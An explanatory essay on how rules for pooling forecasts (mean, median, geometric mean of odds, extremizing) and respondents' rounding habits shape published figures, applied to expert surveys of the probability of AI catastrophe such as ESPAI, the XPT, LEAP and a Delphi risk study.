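The median beat the mean in both groups before extremizing, but the mean was better afterward. The extremizing factors fit Baron and colleagues' explanation that the mean needs more correction than the median because it suffers from both problems, and that less expert people need more correction because they are missing more information. However, Baron and colleagues chose each factor knowing the answers, which makes the extremized scores look better than they should. They have also found other data in which the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already too extreme.

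Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues tested 21 pooling rules on three datasets in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (2021), although only one dataset had enough information to test every rule. Many of the rules give more weight to people who show some sign of good judgement, such as narrower ranges around their estimates or longer written explanations. One gives more weight to people who avoid round numbers.

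| | Will a published finding replicate? | World events, discussion groups | World events, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 150 | 4,844 |
| Questions | 25 | 155 | 304 |
| Share of events that happened | 52% | 19% | 26% |
| Answers pooled per question | 25 | 6 to 48 | 10 |
| Average Brier scores across rules | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

An extremized mean performed best on at least three of four measures in each data set. The ordinary mean was the worst on at least two measures in each set, and the median was among the worst on at least one. The plain average of log odds was mediocre on most measures for the replication questions. Hanea and colleagues suggest that outliers may contain useful information, especially when people still disagree with the majority after discussing a question.

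They also warn that the differences are small and that none of the results is conclusive. Like Baron and colleagues, they tuned the extremizing to data with known outcomes. One of the four measures, informativeness, rewards any figure far from 50%, so an extremized rule has a built-in advantage on it. Extremizing also worked because the average forecast was on the correct side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions. When a group is usually on the wrong side, extremizing makes its forecasts worse.

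A correction tuned on one subject might transfer badly to another. The tuned formula turned a mean of 30% into about 6% for the replication questions. It would reduce the mean of the five catastrophe answers from 13.2% to 0.06%.

During the debate over Sevilla's proposal, one participant compared the rules on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The comparison used two scores, and lower is better for both.

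| Rule, with equal weights | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds did best on both scores, including the Brier score, for which theory favours the ordinary mean. But giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule. It lowered the ordinary mean's Brier score to 0.122, below that of any equally weighted rule in the table.

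A factor of 2.5 was too high for these forecasters. When Sevilla tried 1.5 on recent questions, the extremized figure scored better. The participant who made the comparison replied that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor that suited the older questions would have been too high for the newer ones.

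Another approach is to correct each person's answer before pooling. *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* describes a statistical model that allows for distorted probabilities and for differences in people's expertise. On questions about probabilities with known values, the model's estimates were more accurate than both the mean and the median.

All of these tests use questions that resolve, usually within months, and that seldom have probabilities below 1%. The Metaculus forecasts could not go below 1%. Even with smaller probabilities, the Brier score would hardly distinguish the rules, because it barely penalizes a rule that gives 1% to an event with a true probability of 0.1%. The tests give a modest reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds to the mean for ordinary forecasting questions, but very little evidence on whether 3.5% or 13.2% better summarizes five people's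 views on a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What the figure is for

Engineers who design nuclear power stations have faced a similar choice. To estimate how often an earthquake will shake a site beyond a given strength, analysts combine many models of faults and ground motion, weighting each by their confidence in it. Each combination gives a different annual frequency. The analysts can publish the weighted mean of these frequencies or a fractile, the value below which a chosen share of the weight lies (50% for the median).

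In 2005 Abrahamson and Bommer argued for using fractiles, and McGuire, Cornell and Toro replied with a case for the mean. If models with 90% of the weight give a damaging earthquake a probability of 1 in a million per year, and a single model with the other 10% gives it 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the figure from the other models, and almost all of it comes from the single model. Abrahamson and Bommer worried about this sensitivity for very rare earthquakes. With a fractile, the people responsible for the site can decide openly how cautious to be, for example by designing for the 85% fractile instead of the median.

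The argument for the mean is that it gives the expected damage, which an owner needs to decide whether protection is worth buying. Suppose the earthquake would cause $10 billion of damage, and $500,000 a year would prevent that damage. If the weights are real probabilities, the expected damage is the mean frequency times the cost, or about $1 million a year, so the protection is worth buying. An owner who used the median would calculate an expected damage of only $10,000 a year, save the $500,000, and accept a 10% chance of facing a risk that costs $10 million a year on average.

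The choice between mean and median therefore depends largely on whether the weights can be taken literally. If the analysts gave the alarming model 10% because they believe it has a 10% chance of being right, the mean is appropriate. If they included it mainly to avoid leaving out a dissenting colleague, the 10% is partly a courtesy. Lowering it to 1% would cut the mean by a factor of nine but leave the median unchanged.

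A journalist who wants to report what a typical AI researcher thinks should use the median, since half of the respondents gave that answer or a lower one. A government that wants to compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it might prevent has a better reason to use the mean, because expected harm is proportional to probability. But using the mean this way assumes that every respondent is equally likely to be right. Survey teams give everyone the same weight mostly because they have no track records on questions like human extinction from which to set different weights.

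## What rounding does to each pooled figure

If one of ESPAI's 1,321 respondents believes a catastrophe has a 7% chance and writes 5%, the mean answer falls by 0.0015 percentage points. Rounding changes a published figure noticeably only if many people round in the same direction, or if they round in a part of the scale where the pooling rule is especially sensitive. That part differs for the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the median.

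### The mean

Suppose that everyone rounds to the nearest multiple of some step h, and that their beliefs are spread smoothly over many steps. As in Baird and colleagues' calculation, the errors then almost cancel in the mean. The answers become slightly more spread out, because an error spread evenly between −h/2 and +h/2 has a variance of

h²/12.

The statistician William Sheppard worked out this correction in the 1890s. With steps of 5 percentage points, the added variance is 25/12, or 2.1, equivalent to a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Since variances add, the standard deviation of ESPAI's 2023 extinction answers would have been about 22.95 points without the rounding instead of 23.0, and five extra respondents would make up for the lost precision.

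A mean remains useful even when the steps are very wide. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, who chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of typing a number. If all the ranges were 20 points wide, this would add an error with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which is modest compared with the disagreement among AI researchers. The mean before the event was 50.5%, while the median is known only to fall somewhere in the 40–60% range.

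Sheppard's reasoning breaks down near zero, where many answers to the extinction question lie. Take an invented group whose beliefs run from 0.1% to 1%, with as many people between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 0.5% and 1%, so that every doubling contains the same number of people. The true mean is 0.9/ln 10, or 0.39%. What the survey finds depends on how they treat the bottom of the scale:

| Invented group | Exact beliefs | Everyone rounds to the nearest whole percent | Nobody answers below 1% |
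|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.39% | 0.30% | 1% |
| Median | 0.32% | 0% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | 0% | 1% |

When people round to the nearest whole percent, the 70% with beliefs below 0.5% write 0% and the other 30% write 1%, which makes the mean too low. If the 70% are unwilling to write 0% and write 1% instead, the mean is 2.6 times too high. An analyst who sees only the answers can't tell how far off the mean is in either case.

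In a large survey with a wide range of opinions, these errors are tiny in percentage points. If 40% of the respondents were in the invented group, their rounding would lower the overall mean by 0.04 points or raise it by 0.24, depending on the habit. Neither change would matter much next to a mean of 16.2%. But if nearly all the respondents considered the risk very small, the same habits could produce most of the published figure.

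Rounding can shift the mean more when beliefs are a little higher on the scale. If 30% of a group believe 2% and write 5%, the mean rises by 0.9 percentage points, about one and a half times the sampling error of ESPAI's 2023 mean. Wide gaps between prominent numbers can instead lower the mean. If a fifth of a group have beliefs spread evenly from 15% to 35%, and all of them choose 20% as the nearest prominent number, the mean falls by 1 point. Real respondents also use 15%, 25% and 30%, so the actual effect is probably smaller. These upward and downward biases may partly cancel.

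### The geometric mean of odds

If a share s of the group multiply their odds by r, this rule multiplies the pooled odds by rˢ. In the earlier example of five experts who answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, suppose the most sceptical expert rounds 0.1% up to 1% or down to 0%.

| The most sceptical expert writes | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 13.4% | 5.4% |
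| 0% | 13.2% | 0% |

Rounding one person's answer up to 1% adds about 0.2 points to the mean and nearly 2 points to the geometric mean. Extremizing makes the relative error worse because it multiplies the change in log odds. With an extremizing factor of 2, the rounding raises the pooled figure about 2.5-fold, from 0.13% to 0.32%.

Away from the ends of the scale, rounding changes the geometric mean only slightly. If respondents' beliefs are spread evenly from 2.5% to 7.5% and they all write 5%, the geometric mean rises from 4.8% to 5%.

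The ESPAI answers that Kauk reanalysed run from 0% to 100%, and the 5th percentile is also 0%, so about one respondent in twenty or more must have written 0%. An analyst who wants a geometric mean of the odds therefore has to replace the answers of 0% and 100%. If exactly 5% of the respondents wrote 0%, replacing their zeros with 1 in 1,000 would give pooled odds 1.4 times as high as replacing them with 1 in a million.

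### A 50% that means "don't know"

An answer of 50% from someone who has no idea can distort the result much more than ordinary rounding, because a person whose best guess would have been 2% gives an answer 48 points too high.

If a tenth of a group do this, the mean rises by 4.8 points. Nobody knows how many AI researchers did so in 2023, but if a tenth did, the increase would account for more than a quarter of the 16.2% mean.

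The geometric mean of odds is less affected. Going from 2% to 50% multiplies one person's odds by 49, which multiplies the pooled odds of ten people by about 1.5 (49 to the power of 0.1). A pooled 5% would become 7.2%.

A tenth of the group have moved from below the middle to above it, so the new median is the answer that used to be at the 60th percentile, meaning the answer with 60% of the group at or below it. If people gave finely graded answers, this would usually be a little higher than the old median. With round answers, it could be the same or twice as large.

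### Why the median stands still and then jumps

In a hypothetical survey, 35% of people answer below 5%, 16.5% answer 5%, and 48.5% answer 10% or more. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. A year later, the shares are 34%, 15% and 51%. The middle answer is now 10%, so the median has doubled. But if the answers below 5% average 2% in both years, and everyone who joins the top group writes 10%, the mean has risen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

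Conversely, the median can stay the same when opinion changes a great deal. Ma, Genton and Parzen (2009), in *Asymptotic properties of sample quantiles of discrete distributions*, give the example of the samples (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), which both have a median of 0 although the second has twice as many ones. They propose a median that moves gradually between neighbouring values, which is closely related to the interpolated median.

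In ESPAI's question about five long-run outcomes, the median for the worst outcome stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, although the mean fell. According to Grace and colleagues, the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance dropped from 48% to 38%. In 2023, about 42% of respondents answered below 5% and another 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, so the halfway point was well inside the heap at 5%. In 2022, it was close to the heap's upper edge. If about a dozen more of that year's 559 respondents had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have been 10% in 2022 and would have halved in 2023.

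This makes an unchanged median weak evidence of unchanged opinion. Grace and colleagues call the answers to three questions about a possible "intelligence explosion" remarkably stable since 2016. (The questions concern a rapid speed-up in technological progress once machines can do research.) The median answers across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys were:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
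| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Opinion may have been stable, but the answers could have changed considerably without moving most of these medians. The evidence of stability is better for the general extinction question, where the median was 5% in both 2022 and 2023 and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%.

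A few people's answers can also decide the median. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least 10% on the extinction question, depending on its wording. The 51.4% must come from the version about humans being unable to control AI, because only that version had a median of 10%. It had 661 respondents, so about 340 answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

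The heap at 10% also makes small differences in wording matter. Grace and colleagues describe these people as giving "greater than 10%" in their text, but as giving 10% or higher in their chart. The chart must be right, since the median would be above 10% if more than half had given more than 10%. If answers were finely graded, the two descriptions would include nearly the same people, but here they differ by everyone who wrote exactly 10%.

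The share answering 10% or more in 2024 was similarly close to half. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% gave at least 10% across the three wordings, which is only about 15 people more than half. A reader who knows only that the general question's median doubled can infer that the share answering 10% or more rose from below half to at least about half, but not whether it rose by one point or by ten.

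### The sampling error of a heaped median

A median can also move by chance, because two surveys contain different people. The usual formula for the standard error of a median is

standard error = 1 / (2f√n),

where n is the number of people and f is the density of answers at the median, or the share of the group per percentage point. When many answers crowd around the middle, a few extra pessimists in the sample shift the median only slightly, so a high density means a small error. The formula is a special case of the large-sample result that Ma and colleagues state for data with a density.

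The formula for the median's standard error requires a smooth density of answers near the median, which round answers don't have. The density is infinite at 5%, where many answers coincide, so the standard error there would be zero. Between 5% and 10% the density may be zero, which would make the standard error infinite. An analyst could smooth the data first. In the invented survey, spreading the 16.5% of respondents who answered 5% evenly from 2.5% to 7.5% gives a density of 3.3% per percentage point. With 1,321 respondents, the standard error is then 0.4 percentage points, so the median should nearly always lie between about 4.2% and 5.8%.

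But the median can't be 4.6% or 5.4% if nobody gives such answers. In the invented survey it will nearly always be either 5% or 10%, depending on whether at least 661 of the 1,321 people answer 10% or more. If 48.5% of the population would answer 10% or more, the expected number in a sample is 641, with a standard deviation of about 18. So about 14% of surveys would reach 661 and report a median of 10%, twice the population median, even though they all sampled the same population. The actual standard deviation of the median is 1.7 points, four times what the formula gives.

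The same calculation shows how quickly a larger sample helps. Each entry is the chance that a survey reports a median of at least 10%:

| True share answering 10% or more | 101 people | 501 people | 1,321 people | 5,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 1% | 0.01% | Almost none |
| 48.5% | 38% | 25% | 14% | 2% |
| 49.5% | 46% | 41% | 36% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Jentsch and Leucht (2015), in *Bootstrapping sample quantiles of discrete data*, analyse the last row in its simplest form. They score a fair coin 0 for one side and 1 for the other and take the median of many flips. With an odd number of flips, the median is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many flips there are. A true share of exactly one half is unlikely in a real survey, but with 1,321 people a share of 49.5% makes the median nearly as unpredictable.

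Analysts who don't trust a formula often use the bootstrap. They draw new samples of the same size from the answers they have, allowing each answer to come up more than once, and look at how much the median varies between these samples. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that this tends to work poorly for medians of small samples but says it is acceptable for large ones. That advice suits finely graded data, but Jentsch and Leucht prove that the bootstrap fails for the fair coin, however many flips there are. The median should be 0 in half of the new samples, but the actual proportion is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

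A milder version of the problem affects the invented survey, where the true chance of a 10% median is 14%. In an ordinary sample, the number of people who answer 10% or more can easily be one standard deviation below or above its expected value. The bootstrap estimate of that chance is 2% in the first case and 46% in the second.

Jentsch and Leucht show that drawing smaller bootstrap samples fixes the problem for the coin. In one of their illustrations, they draw 464 flips at a time from 10,000. The same rule would mean drawing about 120 answers from 1,321. In the invented survey, however, this would put the chance of a 10% median at about 37% in a typical sample, which is cautious but much too high, because it partly measures the uncertainty of a survey of 120 people.

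A range of plausible medians is more reliable than a standard error here. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* notes that the interval containing the middle 95% of the bootstrap medians is "not bad", even when their distribution is irregular. An analyst can get much the same interval without a computer by sorting 1,321 answers and reading off the 625th and the 697th. In an invented sample with exactly the expected shares, these are 5% and 10%. Reporting the median as "between 5% and 10%" conveys its uncertainty much better than "5%, give or take 0.4".

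Rounding also complicates comparisons of medians between surveys. *Global comparisons of medians and other quantiles in a one-way design* (2015) examines ways to test whether several groups have the same median when many answers are tied. In simulations with tied values, a test based on the ordinary sample median controlled the rate of false alarms poorly. A test of whether researchers' median rose between two ESPAI rounds could have the same problem. The share who answer 10% or more avoids it because the ordinary formula for a proportion gives its standard error, which is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,321 people.

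Rounding also affects trimmed means, though much less. *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles* (2025) cites a 1973 result by Stephen Stigler that the errors of a trimmed mean don't settle into a bell curve if the cut falls beside a gap in the data. In its simulations of a closely related statistic, the errors still didn't follow a bell curve with samples of 100,000. But a trimmed mean still averages many answers, so it changes only slightly when a few people move their answers across a gap.

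The table shows how different rounding habits affect the three main rules in a survey like ESPAI, where the median is 5% or 10% and some respondents give much higher answers.

| Rounding habit | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps, away from 0% and 100% | Almost no change | Moves to a nearby round number | Almost no change |
| Writing 1% for a much smaller belief | Rises by less than 1 point | No change | Can rise severalfold if many people do it |
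| Writing 0% for a small belief | Falls by less than 1 point | No change | Falls to 0% unless the analyst replaces the zeros |
| Writing 50% for "don't know" instead of 2% | Rises by about 0.5 points for every 1% of the group | Stays the same or jumps | Odds rise by about 4% for every 1% of the group |
| A few people writing 10% instead of 5% | Almost no change | Can double | Almost no change |

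## Surveys of the probability of AI catastrophe

AI Impacts has asked researchers about catastrophe in two ways. In one group of questions, it asks directly for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another question, it asks researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The two approaches produce noticeably different answers, though their results are easy to confuse.

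### ESPAI's direct questions

The direct question has three versions. The general version is about "future AI advances", another is about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems, and the third adds a limit of 100 years. Each respondent sees at most one version. The earliest published answers are from 2022.

| Version | Year | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
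| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | Under half |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 41.2% to just under 50% |
| General | 2024 | Not reported | 18.3% | 10% | About half or more |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | About half or more |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51.4% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41.2% to just under 50% |
| All three combined | 2024 | 1,489 | 18.2% | Not reported | 51% |

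The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from Portfolio. Where the last column has no exact number, the entry follows from the median and, for 2023, from the range of shares that Grace and colleagues report.

The answers contradict one another. If humans lose control of AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the version about control describes a narrower event than the general one. It can't be more probable. Yet in 2023 its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher and its median was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and the standard error of the difference between the means is

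√(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) = 1.2 points,

where 26 and 23 are the standard deviations of the answers. A gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may make the catastrophe easier to imagine, as with the seven-letter words ending in "ing". Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control.

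The mean probability of a catastrophe was 1.8 percentage points lower when the question specified the next 100 years than when it had no time limit, although the median was 5% for both versions. A lower mean makes sense because a catastrophe within 100 years can't be more likely than one at any time.

Grace and colleagues also publish the distance between the quartiles, the two values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. It was 19 points for the general version and 29 points for the version about control in both 2022 and 2023, and 19.9 points for the 100-year version. The quartiles may themselves be round numbers, because 1% and 20% are 19 points apart, 1% and 30% are 29 apart, and 0.1% and 20% are 19.9 apart. If so, about a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less, the range where a percentage is hardest to interpret.

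The quartiles are only indirect evidence of heaping. Counting how many people wrote exactly 5%, 10% or 50% would measure it directly, but nobody seems to have published such a count for ESPAI. It would not be hard to do, because the cleaned 2023 answers are online and Kauk has already used them for his comparison with language models.

### The question about long-run outcomes

The other question tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and asks how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity will be. AI Impacts has used it since 2016, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to the earlier ones. These are the results for the "extremely bad" outcome:

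| Year | Answers | Mean | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | At most 352 | Not reported | 5% | Not reported |
| 2022 | 559 | 14% | 5% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

The press reports on the 2024 survey leave this question out.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 2016 medians of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. Means would have kept that total, but medians need not, because a different person may be in the middle for each outcome. The five medians together therefore cannot be read as one typical researcher's view. Scaling them up to 100% would turn the 5% into 6.25%, which is no more correct, because there is no rule that the missing 20% belongs to the outcomes in proportion to their medians.

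In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad", the worst outcome on the long-run question, was 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" could cover disasters short of extinction and the question assumes a very powerful form of AI, which presumably makes catastrophe more likely. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the two kinds of question comparable, which is true of the medians but not of the upper tails. One respondent in ten gave the worst outcome at least 25% on the long-run question, while about a quarter gave at least 20% on the general extinction question, if that was indeed the upper quartile.

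The question format could explain some of the gap. Someone with no idea may answer 50% to a direct question but only 20% to the long-run one, which has five outcomes. If a tenth of respondents had no idea and answered this way, the direct question's mean would be 3 points higher, a little under half of the gap. People dividing up a total also have to consider good outcomes before settling on a number for the bad one, which may lower their answers too.

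Whether researchers seemed to become more or less worried between 2022 and 2023 also depends on the kind of question. The mean for the worst long-run outcome fell by 5 percentage points, while the mean for the general extinction question rose by half a point. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the true change in its mean could have been anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, but a fall of 5 would be surprising.

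AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which replies to criticism of the survey, points out that every respondent who finished the questionnaire faced both kinds of question, and treats the similar answers to all four questions as evidence that the result is robust. The medians for 2023 are similar (5%, 5%, 5% and 10%), but the means range from 9% to 19.4%. Much of the agreement between the medians comes from heaping. Because few respondents give answers between 5% and 10%, the median rarely falls there, which hides moderate differences. The more limited claim that at least half of the researchers put the risk at 5% or more is better supported. On the long-run question, which had the lowest mean, 57.8% did.

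### Did worry double between 2023 and 2024?

The median for the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10% in the 2024 survey. As the previous section explained, this could happen if the share of people answering 10% or more rose only slightly and passed one half. The shares for each version would show whether it did, but Portfolio gives only the combined share, 51%. The published 2023 figures allow a rough estimate of the share to compare it with.

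In 2023 the share was 51.4% for the version about control and 41.2% for one of the other two. The third version's share must have been between 41.2% and 50%, because 41.2% is the lowest share that Grace and colleagues report and the third version's median was 5%. Weighting each version by its number of respondents puts the combined share for 2023 between 44% and 48%. The rise to 51% was therefore between 3 and 7 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

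The combined mean, which can be calculated exactly, rose from 16.6% in 2023 to 18.2% in 2024, an increase of 1.6 points with a standard error of about 0.8. Both calculations assume that AI Impacts divided respondents among the three versions in similar proportions in the two years. If more people had received the version about control in 2024, the combined figures would have risen even if no one's opinion had changed.

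Worry probably increased, but it didn't double. The mean rose by about a tenth. Most of the change in the median looks like a jump from one common round-number answer to the next. The version of the question about control already had a median of 10% in 2022 and 2023, and a similar shift in opinion would probably have left it there.

A change in who replied may also explain part of the increase. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. If such people are also more likely to answer a survey about it, a lower response rate could raise the average. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and in the 2023 checks, most groups had responded at similar rates.

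IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 2023 median of 5% as a "mean prediction". The actual mean was more than three times as high, so a reader who compared the 5% with the 2024 mean of 18.3% would wrongly conclude that researchers' fears had more than tripled in about a year.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

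Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues asked a narrower question in their 2022 tournament, the XPT, which covered only extinction by 2100 and not disempowerment. Even after months of debate, the domain experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

Karger and colleagues used medians for their main results. With answers this small, the mean depends heavily on a few people. If one superforecaster in twenty had answered 20%, the mean would have been at least 1%, more than twice the group's median, even if everyone else had answered zero.

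Some participants entered exactly 0%. This makes no difference to the median, but an analyst computing the geometric mean of odds would have to replace the zeros with an arbitrary small number.

A median can be an unusual number that no respondent gave. In a group with an even number of members, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, so answers of 0.25% and 0.5% would give 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%. Although the superforecasters' 0.38% looks more precise than ESPAI's 5% or 10%, the second decimal place is therefore no evidence that the group could tell 0.38% from 0.4%.

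The median also does not show the size of the minority that takes the risk seriously. Two groups could both have a median of 0.38%, one with nobody above 1% and the other with a tenth of its members at 30%. A government would want to know which group it was listening to, so it needs the spread of answers as well as the median.

### How a pooling rule "dissolved" AI risk

The choice of average can also affect the conclusion of an analysis that looks much more elaborate than a survey, enough to decide it. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user Froolow, starts from an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith breaks the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, gives each a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the six to get the probability of catastrophe.

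Froolow collected other people's probabilities for these steps and simulated many possible worlds, each time drawing a probability for every step from the range of answers and multiplying them. Most of the simulated worlds had a low risk, because one low number among the six makes the product small, and a few had a very high risk. Froolow summarised the results with the geometric mean of odds, which gave about 1.6%. Froolow argues that we probably live in one of the low-risk worlds, and that simply multiplying the average answers hides this.

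A smaller invented example shows where the low figure comes from. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and half of the respondents give each step a probability of 20% while the other half give it 80%. If the simulation draws each step's probability separately, there are eight equally likely combinations. One gives a risk of 51.2%, three give 12.8%, three give 3.2% and one gives 0.8%.

| How the simulation draws the answers | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
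|---|---|---|
| Each step from a different person | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| All three steps from one person | 26.0% | 8.4% |

The mean in the top row equals 50% × 50% × 50%, the product of the average answers. This always holds when the steps vary independently, so simulating the uncertainty doesn't lower the expected risk. The reduction comes from replacing the mean with another average, and anyone who accepts the case for using the mean in decisions will reject the headline figure. The fact that most of the other combinations are safer doesn't justify ignoring a 1 in 8 chance of a 51.2% risk.

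The bottom row concerns a separate objection. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, because the same views about AI influence all their answers. Drawing each step from a different person loses this correlation by combining optimists' answers with pessimists'. In the example, keeping each person's answers together more than doubles the mean but raises the geometric mean of odds by only about a fifth.

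Froolow's point about the shape of the distribution holds despite both objections. If the risk is either very low or very high, research to find out which would be very valuable, and no kind of average shows that. This supports publishing the distribution, but it is a weak argument for replacing 12.5% with 6.9%.

### What LEAP's panel was asked to predict

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked about the general state of AI in 2030, a question with no official answer to check forecasts against. The institute therefore described several scenarios and asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid-progress scenario was 23%.

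The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed its report after a blogger called titotal objected. According to a reader's comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the new wording is that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The two statements can differ greatly. A panelist might be certain both that progress will be moderate and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. She would then answer 23% as a prediction of her colleagues' opinions, even though she gives rapid progress no chance.

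How closely other answers resemble probabilities depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 5% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The single number she should report depends on how her answer will be scored.

If her penalty is the squared distance between her answer r and the actual share X, its expected value is

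variance of X + (r − mean of X)².

She can't change the variance, so she does best by reporting the mean, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%. This is close to her probability of 20% because she expects the panel to be nearly unanimous in either case.

If her penalty is the absolute distance between her answer and the actual share, she should report the median. Raising her answer by one point brings it closer to the actual share if that share is higher and takes it further away if the share is lower, so she should stop where the share is equally likely to be higher or lower. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the share will be 5%, so her best answer is 5%. If her probability of rapid progress were 60% instead of 20%, her best answer would jump to 90%, while the mean would rise only to 56%.

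Under absolute error, a panelist who answers 5% may privately think that rapid progress has a 20% or 40% chance. Answers for several scenarios also may not add up to 100%. For example, three futures might be equally likely, with 80% of the panel choosing the matching scenario in each and 10% choosing each of the other two. The median share for every scenario is then 10%, so the three best answers add up to only 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%. If the form requires a total of 100%, a panelist has to look for the best combination of answers instead of the best answer for each scenario.

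Each panelist also chooses between mean and median when settling on an answer, and the analyst who later averages the answers can't undo that choice. Squared error is the better rule for this kind of question, provided that the panelists know about it and think it through, which is a lot to expect from busy experts. Even then, the result is a probability only to the extent that the panel will agree about what happened.

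### The Delphi study's five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 international experts rated 24 risks. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if business continues as usual.

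"Catastrophic" means much less here than in ESPAI or the XPT. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists the figures for five of the risks:

| Source of harm | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | Belief, if answers moved halfway to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 23.0% |
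| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| AI arms race | 16.6% | 13.2% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5.6% |

The last column is a calculation about a possible bias. For each risk, the experts divided 100% among five levels of severity. People who divide a total among listed categories tend to drift towards equal shares, a habit that psychologists call partition dependence. With five levels, an equal share is 20%. If an expert gives a weight of λ to equal shares and the rest to her own belief,

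stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × 20%.

With λ at one half, an expert who believes that catastrophe has a 1% chance would write 10.5%, which is above the study's 10% threshold. Even an expert who believes the chance is zero would write 10%. The last column shows the belief that would produce each published figure under the formula.

Nobody has measured λ for these experts, and the value of one half is only an illustration. λ might be close to zero for someone who has worked on a risk for years. But the five published figures lie suspiciously close to 20%, and the same pull could have lifted several of the other risks above 10%. The pull can't explain why the figure for dangerous capabilities is slightly above 20%, and it doesn't change the order of the risks. As with the percentage and "1 in X" questionnaires, the ranking is more reliable than the levels.

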